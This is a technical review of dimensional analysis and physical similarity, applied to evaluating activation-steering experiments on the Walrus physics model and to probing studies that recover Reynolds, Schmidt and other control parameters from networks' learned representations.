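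Some of the dimensionless numbers nearly always differ between a model and the real system. A quarter-scale model ship has to travel at half the speed of the real ship to make similar waves, but at four times the speed to match the Reynolds number in the same water. Engineers then have to judge which mismatch matters less, and this is not always obvious from the equations. Bolster and colleagues report that in a layer of fluid that is both heated and rotating, rotation began to dominate when two thin layers near the walls, one due to rotation and one due to heat, were equally thick. One might have expected the change to come when the forces from rotation and buoyancy were equal.

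### Which numbers exist in which system

The steering experiments on Walrus took concept directions from shear flow and applied them to three other systems in The Well. The four systems have different dimensionless numbers.

| System | Main numbers set before a run | Reynolds number | Péclet number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | Reynolds, Schmidt | imposed | imposed, as Re × Sc |
| Rayleigh–Bénard convection | Rayleigh, Prandtl | an outcome | an outcome, for heat |
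| Euler equations | ratio of specific heats | no finite value | no finite value |
| Gray–Scott reaction–diffusion | scaled reaction rates, ratio of diffusivities | none | none |

For Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid is heated from below, Ohana and colleagues set the viscosity to √(Pr/Ra) and the heat diffusivity to 1/√(Ra × Pr). At a Rayleigh number (Ra) of a billion and a Prandtl number (Pr) of 10, the viscosity is 0.0001 and the heat diffusivity is 0.00001. If the fluid moves at a speed of 0.1 in a layer of height 1, its Reynolds number is 1,000 and its Péclet number is 10,000, but both would be zero if the fluid were at rest. The Reynolds number is therefore a state quantity here, whereas in shear flow it is a control parameter.

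The Euler equations describe a compressible gas without viscosity, so the formula for the Reynolds number would divide by zero. The dataset uses ten values of the ratio of specific heats, from 1.13 to 1.76, and this ratio affects how the pressure responds to compression. The Mach number varies across space and time within a run. The coarse grid adds some numerical viscosity, as it can in shear flow. This gives the simulated gas an effective Reynolds number, but the dataset does not list it as a parameter.

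The Gray–Scott equations for two concentrations A and B are

∂A/∂t = δ_A ∇²A − AB² + f(1 − A)

∂B/∂t = δ_B ∇²B + AB² − (f + k)B

Here δ_A and δ_B are the diffusivities, f is the feed rate and k controls the removal of B. The equations contain no velocity, so no term represents transport by a flow. The moving spots known as gliders have a speed, but it results from reaction and diffusion. Multiplying this speed by the spots' size and dividing by a diffusivity gives a ratio with the form of a Péclet number. Setting that ratio equal to the Péclet number of a fluid would still not turn one set of equations into the other.

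The other datasets share varying amounts of physics with shear flow. Buoyancy in the convection data obeys the same equation as the tracer in shear flow, with the Prandtl number in place of the Schmidt number, but unlike the tracer it also pushes the fluid up or down. In a small, fast eddy where that push is weak compared with inertia, a result from shear flow could hold approximately at equal Reynolds and Péclet numbers. A shear flow at a very high Reynolds number may resemble slow, nearly incompressible flow under the Euler equations, though not the shock waves in the Euler dataset. Gray–Scott shares only its diffusion terms with shear flow.

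Beyond a few such limiting cases, physical similarity neither implies nor rules out transfer between systems with different equations. Such systems may still have features in common, as may systems with different dimensionless numbers.

### A forecaster may need only grid-based ratios

Even for a single equation, a network that predicts the next snapshot might do well without the Reynolds or Péclet number. It receives values on a grid at fixed intervals, so it has to work out how many cells the flow crosses per interval and how many cells diffusion spreads across. With grid spacing Δx and time interval Δt, the relevant ratios are

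UΔt/Δx and DΔt/Δx²

Ratios that involve the time step Δt or the grid spacing Δx can be dimensionless, but they depend on how someone sampled the system. *APEBench* (Koehler, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for networks that forecast physical systems, uses such ratios to identify each forecasting task. It first reduces an equation to coefficients such as UΔt/L and DΔt/L², which determine the change over one time step. It then includes the number of grid points to measure how hard the task is. For advection, the resulting number is UΔt/Δx, which also determines whether a simple numerical solver is stable.

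In the Gray–Scott dataset, for example, the box is 2 units wide with 128 grid points per side, so Δx is 1/64, and snapshots are 10 seconds apart. For substance A, with a diffusivity of 0.00002, the diffusion ratio is 0.00002 × 10 × 64², or about 0.82. Without changing the chemistry, keeping every second grid point in each direction would reduce the ratio to 0.20, and keeping every second snapshot on the original grid would raise it to 1.64.

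Koehler and colleagues also trained a forecaster with only two weights on a pattern moving at constant speed. A standard numerical method for this problem has weights that depend only on UΔt/Δx. The trained weights came within 0.034 of the standard ones after training on single steps, and within 0.01 after training on 50-step forecasts. This suggests that learning to forecast can lead a network towards a grid-based ratio. But the pattern had one fixed speed, so the network could store the ratio in its weights, whereas a physics foundation model has to infer it from the input. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) argues more broadly that neural architectures mirror classical numerical methods, which makes these ratios plausible internal variables for larger networks too.

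Dividing the first grid-based ratio by the second gives UΔx/D, which is the Péclet number divided by the number of cells in the length L. On a fixed grid, that number of cells is constant, so a network that represents both ratios still has enough information to determine the Péclet number.

Rescaling the physical system along with its grid and time interval leaves all these ratios unchanged, so a direction that follows a grid-based ratio can pass the invariance test. Distinguishing it from a direction that follows a physical number requires resampling the same simulation. Fear and colleagues derived their "speed" direction from two groups of shear flows that differed only in the interval between snapshots. The Reynolds and Schmidt numbers were the same in both groups, so the direction cannot count as a direction for either number.

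### Two effects without their ratio

A network might also represent advection and diffusion separately and never combine them. Over a short interval, the concentration of dye changes by about

Δt × (−u ∂s/∂x + D ∂²s/∂x²)

The forecast depends on the size of both terms, and the Péclet number gives only their ratio. If the flow speed U and the diffusivity D both double, the Péclet number stays the same and the dye goes through the same sequence of patterns twice as fast. The forecaster therefore also needs to know how far the dye moves through that sequence between snapshots.

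A network could forecast accurately without a Péclet direction, but its forecasts for dynamically similar systems must still agree after rescaling. If the network stores the logarithms of the strengths of advection and diffusion, their difference gives log Pe up to a constant, and a linear probe can read it. If it stores the strengths themselves, a linear probe cannot compute their quotient, although a small nonlinear probe could. Either network could forecast rescaled systems correctly, so the argument from units is stronger as a standard for a network's forecasts than for the geometry of its activations.

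### The starting state can decide the regime

The same control parameters can also lead to different regimes. The clearest case in The Well is a channel flow of a fluid that contains long polymer molecules. All its runs have a Reynolds number of 1,000 and the same values for the four other dimensionless parameters. Depending on how it starts, the flow can become smooth, become turbulent or form a steady arrowhead-shaped structure. States on the boundary between two outcomes were found by repeatedly halving the gap between a starting state that leads to one and a starting state that leads to the other.

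Shear flow shows a milder version of this. The width of the layers varies by a factor of 16 between starting arrangements. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, Fear and colleagues took their vortex examples from runs with Schmidt numbers of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 5, and their laminar examples from runs with Schmidt numbers of 1 and 10. The tracer is passive, meaning it does not affect the flow, so the Schmidt number cannot explain this split. The split must come from the starting state or the choice of snapshots.

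Dynamic similarity requires two systems to have the same rescaled starting state, so a full description includes dimensionless numbers such as the width of a layer divided by the width of the box. This requirement makes the standard harder to apply, because a complete starting field may take thousands of such numbers to describe, and small differences can grow. Ohana and colleagues note, for example, that the positions of convection cells are highly sensitive to the starting state.

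### When an extreme number still matters

Physicists often ignore a dimensionless number once it is very large or very small. When a bomb explodes in a uniform gas, the ratio of its original size to the radius of the shock wave soon becomes negligible. The energy E, the gas density ρ and the time t then determine the radius. Since E/ρ has units of length to the fifth power over time squared, the radius must grow as (E/ρ)^(1/5) × t^(2/5). The applied mathematician Grigory Barenblatt called this complete similarity, meaning that the result approaches a finite limit as the dimensionless number becomes very large or very small.

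*The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's* (2008) explains that the exponent for a strong implosion does not follow from the units and varies with the parameters of the problem, even though the implosion looks like an explosion in reverse. This is a case of incomplete similarity, in which the result grows without bound or vanishes as the extra dimensionless number becomes very large or very small. The number therefore remains in the answer, raised to a power that dimensional analysis cannot determine.

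Maruoka gives Barenblatt's example of a mound of groundwater that spreads through porous rock while the rock absorbs some of it. Let l be the initial width of the mound and η be l divided by a length that grows as the mound spreads. The initial width still affects the mound's height after a long time, when η is tiny, because the height scales with η^(2c/(3−2c)), where c is a dimensionless property of the rock. For c = 0.5 the exponent is 1/2, so a mound that started half as wide, with the same total amount of water, has a peak about 29% lower at the same late time. *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (2026) finds that the initial length has a similar lasting effect in another nonlinear diffusion problem. *Anomalous scaling and generic structure function in turbulence* (2011) shows how, in a model of turbulence, the overall size of the system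 can still affect much smaller scales.

Incomplete similarity means that a dimensionless number cannot safely be dropped just because it is very large or very small. For example, whether the Euler equations can approximate a shear flow at a very high Reynolds number depends on which property of the flow one wants to predict. Systems with equal dimensionless numbers still behave alike, so two mounds with the same c and the same η match after rescaling.

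The missing exponents must come from data or from solving the equations, so a network trained on data could learn them, like those for the rough pipes described earlier. Cheng and colleagues note that classical methods for finding such exponents involve nonlinear eigenvalue problems or renormalisation, a technique for working out how a system's description changes with scale.

### Shared mathematics across different equations

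All these arguments concern systems with the same equations, or limits of them. A fluid and a chemical reaction need some other common ground. In *Dimensional Explanations* (2009), the philosopher Marc Lange proposes one candidate, using the example of a pressure wave in a water-filled pipe and a wave on a guitar string. The first travels at √(B/ρ), where B is the water's resistance to compression and ρ its density. The second travels at √(F/μ), where F is the string's tension and μ its mass per unit length. Lange argues that the formulas have the same form because the quantities in the two systems have corresponding dimensions. Deriving each formula separately makes the resemblance look like a coincidence.

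The same reasoning supports some transfers from shear flow to Gray–Scott more than others. A diffusivity D has units of length squared over time in both systems, so diffusion alone spreads a small blot over a distance proportional to √(Dt) in time t. This gives some reason to expect a diffusion direction to work in both. The case for a vortex direction is weaker. The rate of turning has units of one over time in both systems, but it comes from a difference in velocity across a layer in shear flow and from reaction and diffusion in a chemical spiral.

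The strongest argument for abstraction across equations comes from the theory of pattern formation. Near the point where a uniform state first becomes unstable, different equations can reduce to the same simpler equation, called a normal form. Michael Cross and Pierre Hohenberg's 1993 review *Pattern Formation Outside of Equilibrium* sets out this theory for fluids, chemical reactions and other systems together.

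Suppose faint stripes begin to appear, and let a be their strength, which may vary slowly in space. Let ε measure how far the system is past the threshold. Weak stripes grow at a rate proportional to ε, and neighbouring regions even out their differences. Sliding the whole pattern sideways makes no difference to the physics, which rules out most of the possible terms that could limit the growth. The simplest one left is |a|²a. In the standard case, this gives

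τ ∂a/∂t = εa + ξ² ∂²a/∂x² − g|a|²a

The original system determines τ, ξ and g. Measuring time in units of τ/ε, length in units of ξ/√ε and strength in units of √(ε/g) removes all the coefficients:

∂a/∂t = a + ∂²a/∂x² − |a|²a

A fluid and a chemical mixture near this kind of threshold therefore obey the same equation after rescaling. If the instability oscillates, the corresponding reduced equation keeps two dimensionless coefficients, and in two dimensions its solutions include rotating spirals. Similarity then depends on those coefficients, so systems with equal values behave alike even if one of them has no Reynolds number.

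A network could in principle learn this common structure, but most of the simulations are far from a suitable threshold. The Well's convection runs start at a Rayleigh number of a million, which is far above the critical value of about 1,700 and roughly where Bolster and colleagues say turbulence begins. The shear flows have Reynolds numbers of 10,000 and above, which are also far from the point where viscosity would prevent the flows from rolling up.

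Gray–Scott looks more promising at first. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025) describes its regimes as oscillatory and Turing-pattern. A Turing pattern, in the strict sense, grows from tiny disturbances in a uniform mixture, which is the situation that normal forms describe. But a steady uniform mixture that contains some B requires

A(1 − A) = (f + k)²/f

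The left side cannot exceed 0.25. The right side is above 0.25 for five of the dataset's six patterns, including the gliders (about 0.33) and the spirals (about 0.26). In those five cases, the only steady uniform mixture has A = 1 and B = 0. A small amount of B added to this mixture dies away, because the reaction that produces B depends on B². These patterns need a large disturbance to start, so a normal form for small disturbances does not apply to the change from gliders to spirals. Simplified equations exist for large chemical pulses, but someone would have to show that they also describe fluid vortices.

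The two kinds of spiral also form differently. A vortex in shear flow carries the tracer around and winds it into arms. In a chemical spiral, the reaction spreads as a rotating wave, without any flow carrying the chemicals around the centre. The arms can look alike in a snapshot, so a network trained on both could connect them through their shape alone.

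## Steering experiments on the Walrus physics model

The main evidence that Walrus connects fluid vortices with chemical spirals comes from steering experiments that Fear and colleagues published in November 2025. They derived concept directions for vortices, diffusion and speed from shear flow, then tried two of them in other physical systems. They wanted to know whether a network trained on numerical fields forms concepts that people would recognise. They had less reason to expect this than in language models, because text is already organised around human concepts, while a network trained on grids of velocities has to infer something like "vortex" from how the numbers change.

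### How the directions are made and added

The method starts with two groups of simulations of the same system, one with a feature and one without it. Fear and colleagues first used vortices, which are easy to see, emerge from small-scale dynamics and have counterparts in other systems. They ran Walrus on segments of each simulation and recorded the activations in the last of its 40 transformer blocks, just before the decoder. In a two-dimensional system, these activations form an array with one axis for time, one for the channels (the list of values for a single patch) and two for position.

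Next they normalised the activations. At each time and position, they subtracted the mean over the training data and divided by the standard deviation. The concept direction is the difference between the two group averages:

Δ = average for vortex runs − average for laminar runs

Both averages contain the same subtracted mean, so it cancels in Δ. Only the division affects Δ, and it shrinks the entries for activations that vary widely.

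This Δ has a separate value for every position and time, so it can contain information about where vortices tend to sit in the source runs, which is of little use in a system with a different layout. For transfer, they also averaged Δ over all positions and times, leaving one value per channel. Adding this averaged direction shifts every patch equally, so the location of any effect must depend on the forecast itself. They also tried the full version in other systems, padding or interpolating it where the grids differed slightly.

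During a forecast, they replaced the activations a with

a′ = a + α (‖a‖² / ‖Δ‖²) Δ

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and α is the steering strength. They then rescaled a′ to the length of a, so steering turns the activations towards Δ without making them larger. By this formula, the push is α‖a‖/‖Δ‖ times as long as a. If Δ is half as long as a, an α of 0.1 gives a push a fifth as long as a, which turns the activations by about 11 degrees if the two vectors are perpendicular. The same α can mean a larger or smaller push for another direction, or for the averaged version of the same one.

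The choice of layer affects what a successful push can show. Only the decoder comes after the last block, so the push goes almost straight into the fields predicted at the current step. The transformer blocks process its effects only at the next step, when Walrus receives the altered prediction as input. A direction could therefore work by adding swirling motion to the fields, which the network then carries forward like any other motion. Fear and colleagues chose the last block because they expected it to hold the most abstract representations. They suspect that somewhat earlier blocks would give similar results, but did not test this.

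### Removing and adding vortices in shear flow

In the first test, Fear and colleagues subtracted the vortex direction from a shear flow with two large vortices, at a Reynolds number of 50,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.2. As they raised the steering strength from 0.3 to 1, the vortices in the last frame of the forecast (frame 64) weakened and gave way to smooth, parallel layers.

They point out that this could have a trivial explanation. Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so a push that sets the changes to zero would leave the smooth starting state in place. Adding vortices is a harder test, because a push that only froze the forecast could not create them. In a laminar flow at a Reynolds number of 500,000 and a Schmidt number of 1, push strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced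 well-formed vortices.

In a laminar run at a Reynolds number of 100,000, adding the full direction at a strength of 0.2 changed the pressure and velocity fields along with the tracer. The changes looked consistent with a real vortex and lasted to the end of the forecast. But subtracting the direction at the same strength inverted the changes in pressure and vertical velocity, whereas a loss of rotation should have flattened the pressure field. Subtracting the averaged direction did not invert the fields, and the flow looked more naturally laminar. However, adding it produced only a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a strength of 0.7.

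Some of the inversion could be real physics. Reversing a small ripple on a shear layer is the same as shifting it by half a wavelength, and the shifted ripple would grow just as well. But a fully formed vortex has low pressure at its centre whichever way it turns, so a negative copy, with high pressure there, is not a vortex. The full direction therefore seems to act at least partly as a fixed spatial pattern that the experimenter adds to or subtracts from the flow.

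### What each direction contrasts

The three directions came from different kinds of contrast, and only one of these varied a similarity parameter while holding the Reynolds number constant.

| Direction | Difference between the two groups | Reynolds number | Systems with reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | vortices present or absent | 10,000 to 500,000 in both groups | shear flow, convection, Euler, Gray–Scott |
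| Diffusion | Schmidt number 0.2 or 10 | 50,000 in both groups | shear flow |
| Speed | every second snapshot or every snapshot | same settings in both groups | shear flow, Euler |

At a Reynolds number of 50,000, raising the Schmidt number from 0.2 to 10 increases the Péclet number from 10,000 to 500,000. In the dataset's units, the tracer's diffusivity falls from 0.0001 to 0.000002 while the viscosity stays at 0.00002. Over the same time, diffusion alone would blur an edge in the tracer about seven times as widely at a Schmidt number of 0.2 as at 10.

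Fear and colleagues tested the direction on a run with the high-diffusion settings. Adding it at a strength of 0.1 made the boundary between the tracer layers more diffuse, and subtracting it made the boundary sharper. Both changes have the right sign, but nobody measured the width of the boundary, so it is unclear which Péclet number the steered forecasts correspond to.

A bigger problem is that the direction also changed the other fields. At a strength of 0.2, adding it enlarged the low-pressure cores and the zones of high and low vertical velocity, and smoothed the gradients in horizontal velocity. Subtracting it did the opposite. None of this should happen in this system, where the Schmidt number affects only the tracer. The paper mentions the smoother gradients as an encouraging sign, but they are what one would expect from higher viscosity or general blurring. So the direction fails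 part of the control test for the Péclet number even in the system it came from.

The choice of source runs may have contributed. The paper's text describes several runs in each group, but the list for the high-diffusion group contains only one. Two runs with the same Reynolds number and starting state have the same velocity field, so subtracting them would isolate the tracer. If the starting states differed, Δ would also contain the difference between the runs' vortices. The lists give each run's Reynolds and Schmidt numbers but not its starting state.

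**Speed.** To find this direction, Fear and colleagues compared a set of simulations using every snapshot with the same set using every second snapshot. Skipping snapshots doubles the grid-based ratios UΔt/Δx and DΔt/Δx² but changes no control parameter. When they added the direction to a shear flow at a Reynolds number of 50,000, its vortex formed much earlier. When they subtracted it, the vortex had barely begun to form by the same frame.

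This direction came entirely from runs that the paper lists as laminar, meaning they were classed as having no vortices, yet it affected the growth of vortices. That suggests it represents the pace of the simulation in some general way. The explanation could be simple, though, because Walrus outputs the change per step, and a direction that makes the predicted changes larger would speed up almost any system.

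**Vortex.** This direction contrasts two regimes. One might assume that the vortex group had higher Reynolds numbers, because low viscosity lets vortices survive. Fear and colleagues do not report averages for the two groups, but one can calculate them from their lists of runs, which together contain each of the 28 pairings of Reynolds and Schmidt numbers in the shear-flow dataset exactly once.

| Reynolds number | Settings in the vortex group | Settings in the laminar group |
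|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 500,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | about 55,000 | about 112,000 |

The laminar group's average Reynolds number is twice the other group's, and its geometric mean Péclet number is also higher, at about 151,000 against 46,000. The vortex direction is therefore not a contrast towards a higher Reynolds number, and any component it has along log Re probably points towards lower values. This conclusion is weak, because randomly dividing the 28 settings into groups of 18 and 10 would give a gap in the Reynolds number at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five.

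As with the runs at a Reynolds number of 10,000, the Schmidt number cannot explain the labels, and the likely cause is the starting state. The 40 starting arrangements in Ohana and colleagues' dataset combine two or four shear layers, two to five blobs that disturb them, and five layer widths. The widths matter especially because a disturbance grows more slowly on a wide layer than on a thin one with the same speed difference. Some of the "laminar" runs may not have rolled up yet in the frames the researchers examined.

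The paper's labels support this explanation. The run with a Reynolds number of 50,000 and a Schmidt number of 0.2 is on the laminar list, but the suppression test used the same setting for its flow with two large vortices. The diffusion list describes that setting as having a single vortex. The setting with a Reynolds number of 500,000 and a Schmidt number of 1 is on the vortex list, but the induction test used it for its laminar flow. These could be clerical errors, but the conflicting labels can also be correct if the researchers used different starting arrangements under the same setting.

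### Transfer to three other systems

Fear and colleagues then added directions from shear flow to forecasts of three other systems: Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a compressible gas under the Euler equations, and the Gray–Scott reaction. They ordered these systems by how much each differs from shear flow. Every steered forecast they show for these systems uses a strength of 0.1, either positive or negative.

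The convection run had a Rayleigh number of a billion and a Prandtl number of 10. Adding the averaged vortex direction made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger, and subtracting it reduced convection. The pressure field changed far more than the buoyancy field. With the full direction, however, both adding and subtracting increased convection and produced large zones of high and low pressure, with the highs and lows swapped between the two cases.

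An unstable layer of fluid could respond to almost any patterned disturbance in this way. Adding a pattern starts warm fluid rising in some places, subtracting it starts warm fluid rising in the places between them, and convection grows in either case. The full direction is therefore poor evidence that Walrus transferred a concept. The averaged direction is better evidence, because adding and subtracting it had opposite effects.

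In the Euler system, adding the averaged vortex direction increased the number and size of rotating features, and subtracting it decreased both. The new rotation appeared mainly at the interfaces around shocks. Adding the speed direction moved the shock fronts ahead of their position in the unsteered forecast, and subtracting it held them back. Adding it also produced rotating features on both sides of one thick shock front, which has no obvious connection with a change of frame rate.

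This side effect could mean that the vortex and speed directions overlap. A flow with vortices changes more from step to step than a smooth one, and the last block gives the decoder what it needs to predict the change. The difference between vortex and laminar runs could therefore include a component for "more change", alongside anything specific to rotation. Such a component would strengthen convection and rotation when added and weaken them when subtracted. The paper does not compare the two directions, so it does not show how large this component might be.

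The Gray–Scott run was of the "gliders" type, with moving spots. When Fear and colleagues added the averaged vortex direction, the gliders turned into spirals very similar to those in the "spirals" runs of the same dataset. Fear and colleagues call this their most surprising result.

The paper says that both vorticity and speed were tested for transfer, but it reports speed results only for the Euler system. The vortex direction contrasts two regimes that span the same range of Reynolds numbers, and the speed direction contrasts two sampling rates. Diffusion is the only direction that comes from a controlled change in a similarity parameter, and the paper reports no test of it outside shear flow. The transfer results therefore neither support nor contradict the idea that directions carry over between systems as one would expect from dimensionless numbers.

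Diffusion would also have given the clearest predictions about where steering should transfer. A direction that specifically represented diffusion should work in convection and Gray–Scott, which share the tracer's diffusion term, but should have no proper counterpart in the Euler equations. Similar predictions for vortices can't be read from the equations.

### The case for a general concept of rotation

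Fear and colleagues conclude that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling" that is not tied to any one physical domain. They take their results as early evidence that scientific foundation models learn physical principles rather than relying only on superficial patterns. They also see practical uses for steering, such as exploring how a flow would look if it were more diffuse, correcting a forecast as it runs, or checking what a model has learned by observing its response to a targeted intervention.

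A good deal of evidence supports this reading. When the researchers changed the activations, the forecast changed, so the effects are more than correlations. In shear flow, pushing the activations either along or against the vortex direction worked, and stronger pushes had larger effects. The pushes also changed the tracer, velocity and pressure together, as one would expect if they acted on something that coordinates all the fields rather than on the tracer alone.

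The effects also tended to appear in physically sensible places. Ohana and colleagues explain that when a heavy and a light fluid mix, rotation arises where pressure forces do not line up with differences in density. Such misalignment is common where shocks meet other shocks or boundaries between gases, and steering added rotation in these places in the Euler system. The averaged direction contains no information about position, so it could not have specified where the rotation would appear.

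Steering adds the same averaged direction to every patch. A spiral extends across many patches and looks different in each, so a uniform change cannot draw one directly. The spiral in the Gray–Scott result has to come from the way Walrus evolves the altered concentrations over many steps. That makes it hard to dismiss the result as the crudest kind of surface feature reuse, in which the network would copy a vortex from its fluid data.

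Walrus may have produced the spirals without applying a shared concept of rotation. The Well contains chemical spirals as well as gliders, so the model may have learned how spirals evolve from the chemical data. The two patterns form at similar reaction rates, so a small shift in the forecast from one regime towards the other could be enough to start spirals. In that case, the steering direction from the fluid data would only have triggered the spirals, and the model's knowledge of their shape and rotation would have come from the chemical data. Comparing the steered forecast with simulations at both sets of rates would show whether it obeys the equations for gliders, those for spirals or neither.

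Fear and colleagues leave a similar question open for shear flow. When the push produces a vortex in a laminar flow, Walrus may be starting from a physically valid disturbance and then forecasting its natural growth, simulating altered but self-consistent physics, or only changing the appearance of the output. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, and the direction would be more than a visual effect only in the first two cases.

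### What the pictures cannot settle

Most of the evidence is pictures. Fear and colleagues describe vortices as larger or better formed and fields as more or less natural, but do not measure vorticity, tracer boundary width or shock speed. They also say that physical plausibility is hard to define when the aim is to add a feature where it would not normally occur. That is true for a vortex in a chemical reaction, but less so within shear flow, where one can check whether the steered fields conserve mass and obey the momentum equation. In a much smaller fluid model, *Readable Is Not Steerable* set numerical thresholds for the size and consistency of an effect, and rejected directions that left grid artefacts in more than 1% of frames.

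Steering also worked less well the further a laminar run was from the vortex regime. The researchers needed a higher steering strength for these runs, and sometimes they could not produce a vortex at all. When they did, the vertical velocity and pressure were completely distorted and unphysical. Runs close to forming vortices needed only a small steering strength, and their fields looked much more reasonable.

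This pattern makes physical sense, because a flow close to rolling up needs only a small disturbance, whereas one with very wide layers or little initial disturbance needs a large one. It fits the view that Walrus evolves the push realistically once it has entered the fields. But it also makes the vortex direction look more like a trigger than a control for a physical parameter, because many different pushes might produce vortices in a flow close to instability, including some unrelated to rotation.

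A fixed push has also failed in another flow model. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) studies a network that forecasts the regular train of vortices behind a cylinder. The predicted vortices gradually drift out of time with the target. Fixed offsets to individual features, like scaling or clamping them, had effects ranging from none to severe damage. A correction that changed smoothly over time and rotated pairs of oscillating features together reduced the error. The task was stricter than the speed test on Walrus, because Hu and colleagues had to shift existing vortices by a set number of frames and scored the result numerically, whereas the speed direction only had to make a vortex appear earlier or later.

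Fear and colleagues' most important omission is that they do not report the effect of adding a vector of the same size in a random direction. If random vectors also turned gliders into spirals, there would be no particular reason to think that the vortex direction represents rotation. The case for a shared concept would be considerably stronger if random vectors only blurred or broke the forecast.

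Even a successful comparison with random vectors would leave some doubt, judging by a language model test in *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026). In that test, a difference-of-means direction had a larger average effect than any of the 320 random directions, but it did not pass a stricter comparison with directions built from the same examples after randomly swapping labels within pairs. There seems to be no published comparison of either kind for Walrus. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, whose sparse autoencoder study of Walrus appeared in June 2026, cite the 2025 version of the steering paper but did not steer the network.

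## Reading dimensionless numbers out of learned representations

The vortex direction in Walrus came from a contrast between two regimes, so it is weak evidence on whether the network represents the Reynolds number. Trying to recover the number from a network's activations is more direct. This tests only read-out, the weakest of the three grades of alignment, but it produces measurements, which the steering experiments mostly lacked.

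Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined what one can recover from learned representations, and their results differ largely because their networks had different tasks. Control parameters are easiest to read from a network that must produce a rule for how the flow evolves. In networks that forecast one step ahead or compress a field, the activations mostly reflect the state of the flow, and the Reynolds number appears mainly through its effects on that state.

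### Recovering the parameters of a simulation

Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, tried to recover control parameters from networks that had received only the fields. They used three datasets from The Well, and the targets were the Reynolds and Schmidt numbers for shear flow and the Rayleigh and Prandtl numbers for convection. The third dataset simulates active matter, here rod-shaped particles that turn chemical energy into motion in a viscous fluid. Its two parameters are α, which sets how strongly the rods drive the fluid, and ζ, which sets how strongly neighbouring rods align.

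The study compares four kinds of network. MPP predicts the next snapshot from the previous ones. Michael McCabe and colleagues introduced it in *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Physical Surrogate Models* (2023), before they built Walrus. VideoMAE hides the same patches in every snapshot and learns to fill them in. A JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) encodes 16 snapshots and learns to predict its own encoding of the snapshots that follow, so it does not have to reproduce every detail of the fields. The network in *DISCO* (Morel, Han and Oyallon, 2025) reads a few snapshots and generates the weights of a second, much smaller network, which then computes the next snapshot.

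| Network | Error, shear flow | Error, convection | Error, active matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.057 |
| JEPA | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.079 |
| MPP | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.230 |
| VideoMAE | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.160 |

These are mean squared errors, averaged over the two parameters of each system. According to *WFAE*, a code repository that builds on the comparison, the parameters were standardised to a variance of 1. Guessing the average for every run would therefore give an error of 1, and DISCO's error of 0.13 leaves 13% of the variance in the shear-flow parameters unexplained.

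For DISCO, JEPA and VideoMAE, Qu and colleagues froze each network and trained an attentive probe on its output. This probe is a small network that learns which patches to weigh most heavily, so it is not linear. A low error shows that the output contains information about the parameters, but not that this information lies along a direction in activation space. MPP was not pretrained on these three datasets, so Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights for the new task. Its errors therefore measure how well the whole network can learn to estimate parameters, not what its activations contained before fine-tuning.

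MPP is the closest of the four to Walrus, which also learns by predicting the next snapshot. McCabe and colleagues tested MPP on estimating the forcing and buoyancy of a fluid, and an earlier method did better on buoyancy. They suggested that predicting a whole field may be poor preparation for estimating a single number. The weaker buoyancy result may instead come from averaging the activations over the field, a practice taken from image classification. DISCO also averages its activations, but it does so throughout training, so it has to learn activations whose average is informative.

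Qu and colleagues conclude that networks trained to predict representations learn more about the physics than networks trained to predict field values, and they count DISCO among the former. That classification is doubtful, because Morel and colleagues trained DISCO by comparing its predicted snapshot with the true one, which is also how MPP is trained. MPP also beats JEPA on convection, although MPP had the advantage of adjustable weights. DISCO probably succeeds more because of its design than because of the space in which its errors were measured.

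### Why DISCO has to encode viscosity

DISCO's large network has about 120 million parameters. It averages what it has learned from the snapshots over space and time into 384 numbers, then uses them to generate the roughly 200,000 weights of the small network. The small network moves the latest snapshot forward in time, as a numerical solver does. A field of 256 by 512 grid points does not fit into 384 numbers, and copying it would be of little use, because the small network already receives the latest snapshot directly and needs only the rule for advancing it.

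Morel and colleagues illustrate this with pure diffusion. A standard solver computes the change at a grid point by adding the four neighbouring values, subtracting four times the central value and multiplying the result by D/Δx², where D is the diffusivity and Δx the grid spacing. The solver's weights depend on the diffusivity but not on the current pattern. The same holds for viscosity in a shear flow. If the Reynolds number rises from 10,000 to 50,000, the weights for viscous friction should shrink by a factor of five, wherever the vortices are.

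The generated weights do behave roughly like this. Morel and colleagues took 128 short sequences from simulations of compressible flow with a viscosity of either 0.01 or 0.1, and mapped the weights DISCO generated for each sequence onto a plane. During training, the points separated into two clusters, one for each viscosity, even though the flows within a cluster started differently. The experiment tested only two viscosities, a factor of ten apart, so it shows that the network distinguishes them, but not that it places viscosities on a scale.

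The rule also requires viscosity, not the Reynolds number. In The Well's shear flow, the same label represents both, so Qu and colleagues' probe could not tell them apart. Convection has a similar ambiguity because the dataset's scaling makes Ra = 1/(νκ) and Pr = ν/κ, where ν is the viscosity and κ the heat diffusivity. A network that encodes ν and κ therefore has all the information needed to calculate Ra and Pr, even if it represents neither. DISCO's error of only 0.01 on convection shows that its 384 numbers contain the coefficients of the equations in the dataset's units.

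This is still an achievement, and it has precedents. In *Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning* (2020), Lu, Kim and Soljačić reported that a network could extract the parameters of simulated systems from noisy data without being given the equations.

### What the average errors conceal

An average over two parameters can hide a failure on one of them. DISCO's average error of 0.13 on shear flow means neither number has an error above 0.26, so the probe recovered both reasonably well. VideoMAE's average of 0.67 could mean an error of 0.34 for one number and 1 for the other, in which case the probe learned nothing about the second.

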